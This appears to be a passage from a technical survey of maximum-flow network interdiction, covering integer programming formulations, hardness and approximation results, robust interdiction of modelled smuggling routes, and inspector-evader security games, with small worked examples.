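The labels describe a cut, with 0 for nodes on the source's side and 1 for nodes on the sink's side. An edge that crosses from 0 to 1 must have either y(e) = 1, which adds its capacity to the total, or r(e) = 1, which uses some of the budget. Both values can be 0 for every other edge. In the two-stage example, p(m) = 1 selects the cut with the two 5s. The budget covers both, so the total is 0. Setting p(m) = 0 selects the other cut, where the lowest total the attacker can reach is 2.

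Without step 2, merging the two minimizations would not give a linear program, because the dual of the problem in step 1 has r(e) multiplied by another variable in its objective. Bentoumi, Furini and colleagues explain in *Integer linear programming formulations for the maximum flow blocker problem* (2025) that Wood originally used this dual and then removed the products, using the fact that the variables are all 0 or 1.

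The program is small, with two variables per edge and one per node, but the whole-number rule makes it hard to solve. In the previous section's network of six roads and three bridges, the best fixed attack on two edges leaves 4 tons. If fractions are allowed, the town can have the label 1/3, each bridge r(e) = 2/3 and each road y(e) = 1/3. This uses the full budget of 2 and leaves only 2 tons. The fractional solution is a mixture of two cuts, and no real attack corresponds to it. On larger networks of roads and bridges, too, the fractional answer equals what the best randomized attack leaves, so the true answer can be almost k + 1 times as large.

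Solvers use the fractional answer as a lower limit to discard cases, so a weak limit leaves more cases to search. One remedy is to add valid inequalities, which are extra constraints that every whole-number solution satisfies and some fractional ones violate. Altner, Ergun and Uhan, in *The Maximum Flow Network Interdiction Problem* (2008), found two families of such inequalities for the version that limits the number of edges attacked. They also proved that even with both families added, no constant bounds the ratio between the best whole-number and fractional answers.

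### Exact methods and the sizes they can handle

Royset and Wood get a lower limit differently, by Lagrangian relaxation. They drop the attacker's budget and instead charge λ for each unit of removal cost. The attacker then either leaves each edge e of the chosen cut, at a loss of u(e), or removes it for λc(e), whichever is less. The best cut is therefore the minimum cut of a network with capacities min(u(e), λc(e)), which is easy to find. Subtracting λB from its capacity gives a lower limit on the flow that any attack within the budget B can leave.

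If the removals at some price cost exactly B, they are the best attack for that budget. Otherwise, the algorithm solves a knapsack problem for each cut whose own lower limit is below the best result so far, and skips the rest. In the worst case, the number of cuts to examine still grows exponentially.

Royset and Wood tested this on a 3 GHz laptop, looking for an attack within 1% of the best for every budget from zero to the amount that stops the flow. Grids of 40 by 80 nodes took between 6 and 28 seconds. When they replaced the search through cuts with a commercial integer-programming solver, CPLEX, the same grids took between 5 and 38 minutes. On a network of the main roads in Maryland, Virginia and Washington, D.C., with about 3,700 nodes and 10,000 edges, their method took at most 8.5 seconds and the CPLEX version at most 23. Their method's advantage was smallest on a few road problems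 where it had to search through hundreds of cuts and CPLEX hardly had to split the problem into cases.

Cormican (1995) developed a Benders decomposition for this problem in a master's thesis. The method solves the attacker's problem using a growing list of flows. If a flow x delivers v tons, removing a set R of edges destroys at most the sum of x(e) over R, so at least v minus that sum still arrives. Each flow on the list therefore gives a lower limit on the delivery after any attack. The method finds the attack that minimizes the highest of these limits, then calculates the true maximum flow after that attack and adds it to the list. It repeats these steps until the limit and the true flow agree.

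In the two-stage example, the first flow might send 5 and 4 tons over the two 5s and fill the second stage. The best attack against this flow alone is on the fuller 5 and the 6, but 3 tons still get through on the other 5. Adding that flow rules out the first attack. An attack on the other 5 and the 6 still looks good until a third flow rules it out. Removing both 5s is then the only attack with a limit of zero. Each round needs one maximum-flow calculation and one small integer program, but Royset and Wood report that the method needs so many rounds that it takes too much computation on larger problems.

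Bentoumi and colleagues ran a more recent comparison on the related blocker problem, where the goal is to find the set of edges with the lowest total removal cost that brings the flow down to a given target. In Wood's program, each edge of the chosen cut counts towards either the removal cost or the remaining capacity. Interdiction minimizes the remaining capacity under a limit on the total cost, while blocking minimizes the cost under a limit on the capacity. Exchanging costs with capacities and the budget with the target therefore turns one problem into the other. The cut edges left in place in one solution are the ones removed in the other.

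They allowed each method ten minutes per problem on one processor thread:

| | Random networks, 40 to 300 nodes (300 problems) | Grids and roads from Royset and Wood (93 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Compact program of Wood's type, solved by CPLEX | 300 solved | 93 solved |
| Best Benders method, with extra inequalities | 225 solved | 41 solved |
| General solver for two-level problems | 28 solved | not tested |

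The compact program took at most about 11 seconds to solve on the road networks, and CPLEX almost always solved it without branching (splitting the problem into cases). Bentoumi and colleagues attribute this to the simplifications and valid inequalities that modern solvers apply automatically before branching. Adding their own inequalities to the compact program made no noticeable difference.

They then increased the size of the random networks until the compact program failed. It solved every problem with up to 700 nodes, 172 of 180 with 1,000 nodes, 34 of 180 with 1,200 and one of 180 with 1,500. These networks are much denser than road networks. Those with 1,000 nodes have between 200,000 and 800,000 edges, while the road network has 3,670 nodes and 10,000 edges. The best fixed attack on a regional transport network can therefore usually be found in seconds.

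### When the problem is easy and when it is hard

Success on road networks doesn't extend to every network. Matuschke notes that if k is fixed, one can try every set of k edges. But even for k = 3, a network with 9,876 edges has 160 billion such sets, and each needs its own maximum-flow calculation.

Wood proved that the problem is strongly NP-hard even when all removal costs are equal. Bentoumi and colleagues add that it remains just as hard when all capacities are equal, which follows from exchanging costs and capacities.

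Planar networks are easier. Wollmer's method solves them in polynomial time when every edge costs the same to attack. With different costs the problem is NP-hard again, because it includes the knapsack problem as the special case of two nodes joined by parallel edges, which is a planar network. But for any ε > 0, Phillips's fully polynomial-time approximation scheme finds an attack within a factor 1 + ε of the best, in time polynomial in the network's size and 1/ε. *Extensions to Network Flow Interdiction on Planar Graphs* (2008) covers attacks on nodes as well as edges.

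Measuring an attack by the flow it destroys, rather than the flow it leaves, makes the best attack intractable to approximate when removal costs differ. Chestnut and Zenklusen show that it is then NP-hard to decide whether a given budget can reduce the flow at all, and an algorithm with any finite approximation ratio for the destroyed flow would have to decide this correctly.

### The link with Densest k-Subgraph

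An NP-hard problem can still have good approximation algorithms. Chestnut and Zenklusen gave the first evidence that interdiction has none. They compared it with Densest k-Subgraph, the problem of choosing k vertices of a graph with as many edges as possible between them. Below, we write q for the number of chosen vertices, because k already stands for the attacker's budget.

Their proof turns any graph H into an interdiction problem on a network whose links carry goods in both directions:

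- The source connects to every vertex of H by a link of capacity 1 that the attacker cannot remove.
- Every edge of H becomes a new node, with links of unlimited capacity to the two vertices it joined. Each link costs 1 to remove.
- Every such edge-node connects to the sink by a link of unlimited capacity, which also costs 1 to remove.

With no attack, each vertex passes on 1 ton. The attacker can shut off a set C of vertices by removing one link for each edge of H that touches C. If both ends of the edge are in C, the attacker removes the link from the edge-node to the sink. If only one end is in C, the attacker removes the link between that end and the edge-node. The attack therefore costs 1 for each edge that touches C, and the remaining flow is 1 ton for each vertex outside C.

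If H has M edges, a budget of M − ℓ lets the attacker shut off the vertices in C exactly when at least ℓ edges lie entirely among the other vertices. Minimizing the flow therefore means finding the smallest group of vertices with at least ℓ edges inside it. For example, a triangle a, b, c with a fourth vertex d attached to c has four edges. With a budget of 1, the attacker shuts off d by removing the link between d and the node for the edge cd, and 3 tons remain. The three vertices still sending goods form the triangle, the densest group of three.

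Chestnut and Zenklusen prove that any other attack on this network can be converted into one of this form without raising its cost or the remaining flow. Suppose an algorithm always finds attacks within a factor α of the best, and let ℓ be the number of edges in the densest group of q vertices. The algorithm yields a group of at most αq vertices with at least ℓ edges inside. Choosing q of these vertices at random keeps, on average, at least about 1/(2α²) of the edges, and a simple deterministic procedure achieves the same bound. Since ℓ is unknown, the full algorithm tries every possible value.

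A good approximation for interdiction would therefore give a good one for Densest k-Subgraph, where decades of work have produced only weak guarantees. The best ratio Chestnut and Zenklusen cite is slightly more than n^(1/4) for a graph with n vertices. The interdiction network can have about n² nodes, so the guarantee weakens when it is carried over to Densest k-Subgraph. A ratio clearly below n^(1/16) for interdiction would improve on the best cited ratio.

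This is evidence that the problem is hard, provided that Densest k-Subgraph is hard. Later work sometimes overstates the result. *Robust Network Flow Interdiction Problems with Applications to Counter-Narcotics* (Gupta, Marathe and Vullikanti, 2026) describes interdiction as hard to approximate within a factor of n^ε for any ε > 0, which Chestnut and Zenklusen did not prove. It does follow, under two separate assumptions from complexity theory, that no polynomial-time algorithm can get within a factor of 1 + ε of the best attack for every ε > 0.

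### Attacks with a guarantee

The earliest guarantee for general networks allows the attacker to overspend. *A Decomposition-Based Pseudoapproximation Algorithm for Network Flow Inhibition* (Burch, Carr and colleagues, 2003) starts from the fractional version of the integer program. According to Gupta and colleagues, the key idea is to write the fractional solution as a mixture of two whole-number attacks. One stays within the budget B but may leave too much flow, while the other leaves no more flow than the best attack within the budget but may exceed it.

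Let λ be the weight of the cheap attack in the mixture. The average flow of the two attacks is at most the best possible flow, OPT, so the cheap attack leaves at most OPT/λ. The average cost is at most B, so the expensive attack costs at most B/(1 − λ). As λ increases, the first bound falls and the second rises. Therefore, for any ε > 0, either the cheap attack leaves at most (1 + 1/ε)OPT or the expensive one costs at most (1 + ε)B, but the user cannot choose which.

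The example with six roads and three bridges shows how weak this guarantee can be. The fractional solution puts weight 2/3 on removing all three bridges and 1/3 on removing nothing. For ε = 1, the algorithm may return the attack on all three bridges, which stops the flow but costs 3 when the budget is 2. For ε = 1/2, it may return the empty attack, which leaves 6 tons. That is within the guaranteed factor of 3, because the best attack within the budget leaves 4 tons.

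Chestnut and Zenklusen found the first algorithm that respects the budget and has a guaranteed ratio. It applies to undirected networks with n nodes and m edges. If all removal costs are 1, it works as follows:

1. The best attack removes the B largest edges of some cut C*. Guess the largest edge of C* that stays, by trying all m possibilities. This divides the network's edges into small ones, which stay if they are in C*, and large ones, which the attacker removes if they are in C*.
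2. For every pair of nodes, find the smallest capacity of small edges that separates them. Guess the highest such number, κ, among the pairs that C* separates. Since the small edges of C* separate each of these pairs and have total capacity OPT, κ is at most OPT.
3. Any pair with a number above κ must be on the same side of C*, so merge the two nodes. Then find the cut with the fewest large edges and remove those edges. C* is still available after the merging and has at most B large edges, so the new cut fits the budget.
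4. The small edges of the new cut remain. At most n − 1 of the minimum cuts from step 2 cover them all, and each has capacity at most κ. The remaining flow is therefore at most (n − 1)OPT.

When removal costs differ, the method must also solve a knapsack problem, and an approximate solution to that problem doubles the ratio to 2(n − 1). The running time is of the order of m^(5/2)n³, which is about 5 × 10²⁰ steps for a network the size of Royset and Wood's road network. On that network, the attack is guaranteed to leave at most 7,342 times as much flow as the best attack would. The result matters for theory because it shows that some guarantee is possible, but in practice the integer program finds the exact answer on such a network in seconds.

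Guarantees have improved slowly. *Approximation algorithm for maximum flow network interdiction problem* (Afsharirad, 2020) proposes a heuristic that searches for a good cut to attack and derives a bound on its error. A 2026 overview by Gupta and colleagues still relies on Burch and colleagues for algorithms and on Chestnut and Zenklusen for hardness, and otherwise points to advances in integer programming. *A survey of network interdiction models and algorithms* (2020) also concentrates on mathematical programming. Much of the other research studies new versions of the problem, which are surveyed in *Interdiction in network maximum flow and related problems* (Ausiello, Balzotti and colleagues, 2026).

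### Removing part of an edge's capacity

An attacker may also be able to reduce an edge's capacity without destroying the edge, for example by damaging one track of a double-track railway. Whether this makes the problem easier depends on the costs.

In the simplest case, every ton of capacity costs the same to remove. If the minimum cut has capacity C and the attacker can remove B tons, the best attack leaves a flow of C − B, or zero if B exceeds C. The attacker can remove at most B tons from any cut, so the flow cannot fall below C − B, and removing all B tons from the minimum cut reaches that limit. In the two-stage example, a budget of 2 tons reduces the flow from 9 to 7.

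With arbitrary costs the problem is NP-hard again. If destroying any edge completely costs 1 and destroying a fraction of it costs that fraction, an attacker with a budget of k does best within a given cut to remove the k largest edges completely. Partial damage then gives no advantage, and the problem is the same as the strongly NP-hard one with whole edges. If costs differ, the best attack within a cut removes edges in decreasing order of capacity per unit of cost and leaves at most one of them partly damaged. This sorting rule replaces the knapsack problem, but the attacker still has to find the right cut.

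Allowing partial damage differs from dropping the whole-number rule in Wood's program. Dropping the rule also lets the cut be fractional, which has no physical meaning. On the six roads and three bridges, this relaxation gives 2 tons. An attacker who can damage edges partially still cannot get below 4 tons, because a partly damaged bridge still has unlimited capacity.

The problem becomes easy if the planner has to send everything along one path. In *The continuous maximum capacity path interdiction problem*, Tayyebi, Mitra and Sefair (2022) consider a planner who wants the path with the largest capacity, which is the capacity of its narrowest edge. The attacker can reduce each edge's capacity by any amount at a fixed price per ton. To bring every path down to z tons, the attacker has to bring every edge of some cut down to z. The cheapest such cut is a minimum cut in a network where each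 edge's capacity is the price of reducing it to z. The best attack uses the smallest z that the budget can pay for. In the five-edge network of the first section, the widest path carries 3 tons. At a price of 1 per ton, a budget of 2 reduces this to 2 tons by removing one ton each from s→w and v→t.

Tayyebi and colleagues find the smallest z in polynomial time with a version of Newton's method. They also prove that the corresponding zero-sum game always has an equilibrium in pure strategies, so neither side needs to randomize. This search no longer works when the planner can use many paths at once, because the attacker then has to consider the total capacity left in a cut.

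### Networks whose structure is uncertain

All these methods need a complete list of edges and capacities, which nobody has for smuggling networks. Gupta and colleagues therefore looked for one attack that works reasonably well on many possible networks.

They began with an existing model of cocaine routes through Central America that has 156 nodes and 1,006 edges, with Colombia as the source and Mexico as the sink. The node locations come from earlier research, but there is little evidence for the individual edges and none for their capacities. They also used estimates of how much cocaine passes through 22 administrative regions.

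From these they generated 2,560 networks. For each network, they removed edges longer than a cutoff between 500 and 2,000 km, restored some of them at random, and added short edges where nodes had become isolated. They then used a linear program to assign traffic to the edges so that the regional totals matched the estimates as closely as possible, and used this traffic as the edge capacities. Gupta and colleagues kept the 230 networks whose regional totals differed from the data by at most 50% on average.

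The attack removes nodes, and each uses the same amount of the budget. For a single network, the integer program is a version of Wood's. The robust version has separate cut variables for each of the 230 networks but shares one set of removal variables, so it removes the same nodes from all of them. It minimizes the largest flow remaining in any network.

Attacks with small budgets reduced the flow steeply, but the best nodes to remove varied a lot between networks, and varied less as the budget grew. The robust attack left flows within the range achieved by the best attacks for individual networks when budgets were small, but did worse than those attacks at larger budgets because it had to remove the same nodes in every network. Some nodes appeared repeatedly in the solutions across networks and budgets, and Gupta and colleagues regard these as likely bottlenecks.

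Gupta and colleagues' capacity estimates probably make the attacks look more effective than they would be. They set each edge's capacity to exactly the traffic that the linear program assigned to it, so no route has spare room for displaced goods. Smugglers who can send more along other routes would lose less. They also count a network as consistent with the data when its average error is as high as 50%, which is a loose standard. They leave a comparison with simpler methods, such as planning for a single network, to future work.

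## Linear programs for randomized attacks and flows

The best fixed attack is hard to find because the attacker must either remove an edge or leave it alone. An attacker who randomizes can remove an edge with probability 1/3, for example. If the budget covers only one edge, a small linear program finds the best probabilities. For larger budgets the exact program is usually too big to write down, but a simpler one gives the planner a guaranteed amount of delivered flow. Some changes to the rules also make the game easy to solve.

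### One removable edge

Suppose the attacker removes edge e with probability r(e), and these probabilities add up to 1. Removing e destroys exactly the x(e) tons on it, provided that no goods move in cycles. The average delivery is therefore the total flow minus the sum of r(e)x(e), which is also the planner's score in step 2 of the derivation of Wood's integer program. Bertsimas and colleagues take the dual of the planner's problem and let the attacker choose r in the same minimization:

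minimize Σ u(e)y(e)
subject to y(e) + r(e) ≥ p(j) − p(i) for every edge e from i to j,
Σ r(e) = 1,
p(s) = 0, p(t) = 1, and r(e), y(e) ≥ 0.

This is Wood's program with a budget of one edge and without the whole-number rule. The fractional solution gives only a lower limit on the delivery under a fixed attack, but it is exact for a randomized attack on one edge, because r(e) = 1/3 then means that edge e is removed with probability 1/3.

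Summing the first constraint along a path from s to t cancels the labels p except at the two ends and leaves Σ y(e) ≥ 1 − Σ r(e), where the right-hand side is the probability that the attack misses the path. The variable y(e) is the average number of tons the planner would gain from one more ton of capacity on e, so it is zero on any edge with capacity to spare. The label p(i) is the share of the total of r and y between source and sink that lies before node i.

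The network of six unit roads and three unlimited bridges is small enough to solve by hand. On the bridges, y must be 0, since any other value would make the objective infinite. If the town between the roads and the bridges has label p, each bridge must have r ≥ 1 − p. The three bridges then take at least 3(1 − p) of the total probability, so p must be at least 2/3. The attacker can spread the remaining 3p − 2 over the roads, which lowers the objective from 6p to 6p − (3p − 2) = 3p + 2. This is smallest at p = 2/3, where the attacker removes each bridge with probability 1/3 and the value is 4 tons. The best fixed attack removes a road and leaves 5 tons.

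The planner can find a robust flow by solving the dual program, which maximizes the total flow minus θ, with no edge carrying more than θ. Here the planner sends 2 tons over each bridge and is sure to deliver 6 − 2 = 4 tons. Matuschke credits this one-edge result to Aneja, Chandrasekaran and Nair, and notes that a simple rounding argument extends it to goods that come in whole units. The program has two variables per edge and one per node. For the road network around Washington, D.C. that Royset and Wood used, that makes about 23,000 variables, which is a routine size for a linear program.

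### An inspector and an evader

The attacker also chooses a single edge in Washburn and Wood's game between an inspector and a smuggler, or evader. Let d(e) be the probability of detection if the evader crosses edge e while the inspector is watching it. One maximum-flow calculation gives both players' probabilities:

1. Let x(e) be the probability that the evader's path uses e. These numbers form a flow of total size 1, and an inspector at e succeeds with probability d(e)x(e).
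2. The evader wants the largest of these products, v, to be as small as possible. Since x(e) ≤ v/d(e) on every edge, dividing the flow by v gives a flow of size 1/v in a network with capacities 1/d(e). The smallest v is therefore 1/M, where M is the maximum flow in that network.
3. The evader divides a maximum flow into paths and takes each path with probability equal to its flow divided by M.
4. The inspector watches only the edges of a minimum cut, each with probability 1/(d(e)M). These probabilities add up to 1 because the cut has capacity M. Every path crosses the cut, so the inspector detects the evader with probability at least d(e) × 1/(d(e)M) = 1/M.

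Suppose the detection probabilities in the five-edge network are 1/6 on s→v and w→t, 1/3 on s→w and v→t, and 1/2 on v→w. The capacities 1/d(e) are then 6, 6, 3, 3 and 2, as in the original example, where the maximum flow was 8. The evader takes s→v→t and s→w→t with probability 3/8 each and s→v→w→t with probability 2/8. The inspector watches s→w and v→t with probability 3/8 each and v→w with probability 2/8. The chance of detection is 1/8 on every path.

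If detection is certain on every edge, all capacities are 1 and the value of the game is one divided by the number of edges in the smallest cut. If that cut has four edges, the evader gets through three times out of four.

### Exact programs for several edges

When the attacker removes k edges, the planner in the path-based model chooses an amount x(P) for every path P. Let λ be the largest loss that any attack can cause. The planner's program is:

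maximize Σ x(P) − λ
subject to Σ x(P) over the paths through e ≤ u(e), for every edge e,
Σ x(P) over the paths that R hits ≤ λ, for every set R of k edges,
x(P) ≥ 0 for every path P.

The first group of constraints keeps the flow within the capacities. The second makes λ at least as large as the loss from each possible attack, counting each path once even if the attack removes several of its edges. Because the objective subtracts λ, the best solution makes λ equal to the largest of these losses.

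The dual is the attacker's program, with a probability α(R) for each set of k edges:

minimize Σ u(e)y(e)
subject to Σ y(e) over the edges of P + Σ α(R) over the sets that hit P ≥ 1, for every path P,
Σ α(R) = 1,
y(e) ≥ 0 and α(R) ≥ 0.

As in the one-edge program, the values y(e) along a path must add up to at least the probability that the path survives. For six roads, three bridges and k = 2, the best solution gives each of the three pairs of bridges probability 1/3 and each road y = 1/3. Each path is then hit with probability 2/3, and its road's y value supplies the remaining 1/3. The objective is 6 × 1/3 = 2 tons.

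That small network already has 18 paths and 36 pairs of edges, so the planner's program has 19 variables (one per path, plus λ) and 45 constraints (one per edge and one per pair). In general, with m edges, the planner's program has one more variable than there are paths, and m plus "m choose k" constraints. In the attacker's program these two numbers are swapped. A grid of 20 by 20 nodes, with edges running only right and down, has 760 edges and about 35 billion paths between opposite corners. For k = 2, a computer can list the planner's 289,180 constraints, but there are far too many variables to list.

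The planner never needs more paths than there are constraints, so for a fixed k some best plan uses relatively few paths. To find them, one could start with a few paths and look for another whose constraint in the attacker's program is violated. If the attacker can remove only one edge, this search is a shortest-path problem with length y(e) + r(e) on each edge. If the attacker can remove two, an attack on two edges of the same path counts only once, so the chance of the path being hit is not a sum over its edges and ordinary shortest-path methods fail. The path-based game is NP-hard for k = 2.

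The edge-based game can be solved without listing paths. The planner chooses one flow x and, for every attack R, a second flow that stays within x and avoids R. The program maximizes the smallest amount that any of these second flows delivers. Bertsimas and colleagues point out that this takes polynomial time for a fixed k. The program is still large, since the grid with k = 2 needs a separate flow for each of 288,420 attacks, or about 219 million variables.

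### A cap on every edge

A much smaller program extends the planner's side of the one-edge game to k edges. The planner chooses a flow x and a cap θ:

maximize (total flow) − kθ
subject to flow conservation, 0 ≤ x(e) ≤ u(e) and x(e) ≤ θ for every edge e.

This is a maximum-flow problem with one extra variable. Removing k edges destroys at most kθ tons, even if the planner cannot re-route anything, so the planner can guarantee delivering the optimum in either model. This guarantee holds however the planner divides the flow into paths.

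A higher cap lets more goods through but increases the possible loss. With six roads, three bridges and k = 2, the bridges limit the flow to 3θ as long as θ is at most 2, and the guarantee is 3θ − 2θ = θ. Once θ reaches 2, the roads are full, so raising the cap further would add no flow and would lower the guarantee by 2 tons for every extra ton of cap. The best guarantee is therefore 2 tons, which is the exact value of the game.

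The capped program is also the dual of Wood's program without the whole-number rule, when removing any edge uses one unit of the budget. This is why the fractional solution for that network gave 2 tons in the previous section. Any limit on how far the capped program can fall short therefore also limits how far off Wood's fractional answer can be.

Bertsimas and colleagues derive such limits from the cuts at the best cap. Let F be the total flow there and L = F − kθ the guarantee (if several caps are equally good, take the largest). With all capacities cut down to θ, some minimum cut has fewer than k edges whose original capacity exceeds θ, because otherwise raising the cap would not reduce the guarantee. Some minimum cut also has at least k edges with capacity θ or more, because otherwise lowering the cap would help. The argument then has two cases:

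- **F is less than (k + 1)θ.** The cut with at least k edges at the cap has exactly k of them, since k + 1 would carry more than F. Removing those k edges leaves exactly F − kθ = L. The fixed, edge-based and path-based values are all L.
- **F is at least (k + 1)θ.** Then L is at least F/(k + 1). An attacker who removes the oversized edges of the other cut leaves at most F, so the best fixed attack leaves at most (k + 1)L.

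The randomized edge-based value is at most kL by a similar argument. If the other cut has oversized edges, removing all of them leaves at most F − θ, because each accounts for θ tons of F. If it has none, the capped flow is a maximum flow for the whole network, and Bertsimas and colleagues prove that the value is then exactly L. In the second case above, L is at least θ, so F − θ = L + (k − 1)θ is at most kL. Since the path-based value is at least L, this proves the bounds of k + 1 and k from the comparison of the models.

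In the path-based model the attacker can combine the two cuts. Suppose one has b oversized edges and the other has a edges at the cap. The attacker removes all b and spends the remaining k − b removals on a random choice among the a edges. The worst case for the approximation is a = k + 1 with b equal to k/2, rounded down. The path-based value is therefore at most

1 + ⌊k/2⌋⌈k/2⌉/(k + 1)

times L, where ⌊ ⌋ and ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding down and up.

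| Edges removed, k | Best fixed attack, at most | Edge-based value, at most | Path-based value, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2L | L | L |
| 2 | 3L | 2L | 1.33L |
| 3 | 4L | 3L | 1.5L |
| 5 | 6L | 5L | 2L |
| 10 | 11L | 10L | 3.27L |

The factor of 4/3 for k = 2 is the most useful entry, because the path-based game is already NP-hard at k = 2. For large k, the path-based factor grows like k/4. These are worst-case factors, but Bertsimas, Nasrabadi and Stiller had earlier found that the capped program gave good solutions in computational tests.

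Adding one edge is enough to reach the factor 4/3. Suppose a highway of capacity 6 runs beside the six roads from the source to the same town. The best cap is 3. The roads then carry 6 tons, the highway 3 and each bridge 3, so the guarantee is 9 − 2 × 3 = 3 tons. A planner who instead sends 6 tons by road and 6 by highway, and divides both loads equally among the bridges, is sure of 4 tons. Losing two bridges leaves 4 tons, and so does losing the highway and one bridge. The attacker can limit the planner to 4 tons by removing the highway and a random bridge. The capped program rules out the better plan because the highway would carry more than each bridge, and the program subtracts a full θ for every removed edge, even if the edge carried less.

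Multi-route flows give another approximation. A (k + 1)-route flow is a combination of bundles, each of which divides its goods equally among k + 1 paths that share no edges. Removing k edges cuts at most k paths in each bundle, so at least 1/(k + 1) of the goods arrive. Matuschke reports that Baffier and colleagues used such flows to guarantee at least 1/(k + 1) of the best possible delivery. No edge in a (k + 1)-route flow of size F carries more than F/(k + 1), so that flow and that cap are always feasible in the capped program. The program's optimum is therefore at least F/(k + 1), the amount guaranteed by the multi-route argument.

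### Paying for attacks instead of having a budget

The game becomes much easier to solve if the attacker can remove any number of edges but pays for each one. In *Probability Distributions on Partially Ordered Sets and Network Interdiction Games*, Dahan, Amin and Jaillet define a path-based game in which each edge has an attack price and a transport cost that the planner pays in advance.

The players may value a ton differently, so we convert all costs into tons. Let c(e) be the lost flow that would exactly offset the attacker's cost of removing e. Let b(P) be the transport cost of path P as a share of the planner's gain from a delivery. The game is not zero-sum, because the planner does not receive what the attacker pays. But a player's best responses do not change when we add to that player's payoff an amount that depends only on the opponent's choice. The game therefore has the same equilibria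 as a zero-sum game in which the planner's payoff is the amount delivered, minus the transport costs, plus the cost of the attack.

The planner's best average flow solves an ordinary flow problem:

maximize Σ (1 − b(P))x(P)
subject to the flow on e being at most u(e) and at most c(e), for every edge e.

This is again a capped flow, with a separate cap for each edge. If more than c(e) tons crossed e, the attacker would profit from removing it. The dual has variables y(e) for the capacity limits and r(e) for the price limits:

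minimize Σ (u(e)y(e) + c(e)r(e))
subject to Σ (y(e) + r(e)) over the edges of P ≥ 1 − b(P), for every path P, and y(e), r(e) ≥ 0.

Dahan, Amin and Jaillet prove that in equilibrium the attacker removes each edge with probability r(e), and hits each path P with probability at least 1 − b(P) − Σ y(e). The attacker's average profit is zero, because the flow on the removed edges is worth exactly what the attacks cost. The planner's profit is the sum of u(e)y(e), and it comes entirely from edges that are filled to capacity and too expensive to attack.

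Solving the game directly would require a constraint for every set of edges, or about 4 × 10³¹ constraints for the 105 links in Harris and Ross's railway network. But the flow problem has an equivalent form with only a few variables per edge and node, which any minimum-cost flow algorithm can solve.

Dahan and Amin (2015), in *Network Flow Routing under Strategic Link Disruptions*, had already solved a simpler case, in which every edge costs the same to attack per ton of capacity and some maximum flow uses only paths with the lowest transport cost. Suppose that in the five-edge network every route costs 1 per ton, a delivered ton is worth 4 to the planner, and a destroyed ton is worth 2 to the attacker, who pays 1 per ton of capacity attacked. In one equilibrium, the planner sends the maximum flow of 8 tons half the time and nothing otherwise, while the attacker removes the whole minimum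 cut with probability 3/4 and nothing otherwise. Both make an average profit of zero, and 8 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1 ton arrives on average.

If a delivery becomes worth 8 to the planner instead of 4, the attacker strikes with probability 7/8 and only half a ton arrives on average. The attacker has to strike more often because a planner who gains more from each delivery would otherwise ship every time. Dahan and Amin find that in every equilibrium of this simpler game, the average delivery falls as either player's value for a ton rises.

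A real attacker may not have the budget to remove a whole cut at once. Dahan and Amin (2016), in *Security Games in Network Flow Problems*, ask how large the players' budgets must be for these results to hold. The attacker can reduce the cost of the largest single attack by randomizing among attacks that each remove part of a minimum cut. Dahan and Amin use an integer program to minimize this cost. The resulting budget is sufficient for the attacker but may be larger than necessary.

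### From edge probabilities to an attack

The flow problem gives the attacker a probability for each edge, but the attacker must draw a set of edges. Drawing each edge independently can hit some paths too rarely. Take the network with the highway again, where transport is free and every edge has a price of 3 tons. One optimal solution has r = 1/2 on the highway and on each bridge, and y = 1/2 on each road. The attacker must then hit a path that uses the highway with probability 1. Independent draws hit it with probability only 3/4, because they sometimes remove both the highway and the path's bridge and sometimes neither.

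Matuschke (2022), in *Decomposition of Probability Marginals for Security Games in Max-Flow/Min-Cut Systems*, gives a rule that coordinates the draws:

1. Give each edge a length equal to r(e) + y(e), plus its share of the transport cost.
2. For each edge e, find the shortest distance a(e) from the source to the start of e. If this is more than 1 − r(e), use 1 − r(e) instead.
3. Draw one number τ at random between 0 and 1, and remove every edge for which a(e) ≤ τ < a(e) + r(e).

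Each edge occupies an interval of length r(e), so the attacker removes it with probability r(e). Along any path, the next edge starts no later than the previous edge's distance plus its length, and the lengths add up to at least 1. The attack can miss the path only if τ falls in the gaps due to y(e) and the transport costs. The total length of these gaps is at most the survival probability that the attacker can allow.

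In the example, the highway starts at distance 0 and occupies the interval from 0 to 1/2. The bridges start at distance 1/2 and occupy the rest. So the attacker removes the highway half the time and all three bridges the other half, and nothing sent by highway arrives. A standard shortest-path algorithm finds all the distances in one run. The attacker needs at most 2m + 1 different attacks for a network with m edges.

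This attack removes one edge half the time and three edges the other half, so it removes two on average. It leaves 3 tons on average, exactly what the capped-flow program guarantees for k = 2. An attacker who may never remove more than two edges leaves 4 tons. In general, the capped program gives the exact value of the path-based game if the budget has to hold only on average. Under a strict budget, the attacker needs more than the right removal probability for each edge, because the attack must match those probabilities without ever drawing a set that is too large.

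### When edge probabilities are enough

If a randomized attack must hit each path with at least a given target probability, the edge probabilities along each path must add up to at least that path's target. Dahan, Amin and Jaillet show that this condition is also sufficient in a network without directed cycles, if the targets obey a conservation law. The law requires that when two paths meet and exchange their remaining parts, the sum of their targets stays the same. Targets of the form 1 minus a sum over the path's edges always obey it, because the two new paths together use the same edges as the old ones.

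They also give an example where the law fails. Six checkpoints form five routes: 1-3-5, 1-4-5, 1-4-6, 2-4-5 and 2-4-6. The inspector wants to watch checkpoints 1, 4 and 5 with probability 0.4 each, and to hit every route with probability at least 0.8, except 2-4-6, for which 0.4 is enough. The probabilities along each route add up to at least the required value. But the inspector hits 1-3-5 with probability 0.8 only by never watching 1 and 5 together. Routes 1-4-6 and 2-4-5 rule out the other two pairs in the same way. The inspector could then watch only one of the three checkpoints at a time, which is impossible because their probabilities add up to 1.2, more than 1.

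Dahan, Amin and Jaillet's results cover only networks without directed cycles. Matuschke's rule works in any directed network, so the priced game can also be solved on ordinary road networks, which contain cycles. For all targets of the form 1 minus a sum over edges, Matuschke also shows that edge probabilities can replace probabilities over sets of edges exactly when the system of routes has maximum flow equal to minimum cut for every choice of capacities. For other systems, deciding whether given edge probabilities can meet the targets may be NP-complete. If the edge probabilities along each route have a large enough sum, the inspector can still hit every route with at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of its target probability.

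The same method works for an inspector who wants to deter smugglers as cheaply as possible. Suppose a successful trip earns a smuggler 6, minus a travel cost of 1, and being caught costs 10. The smuggler stays home if the chance of being caught is at least (6 − 1)/10 = 1/2. The inspector minimizes the total cost of inspections while keeping the sum of the inspection probabilities on each route's edges at or above that route's threshold. A shortest-path calculation checks whether any route falls short.

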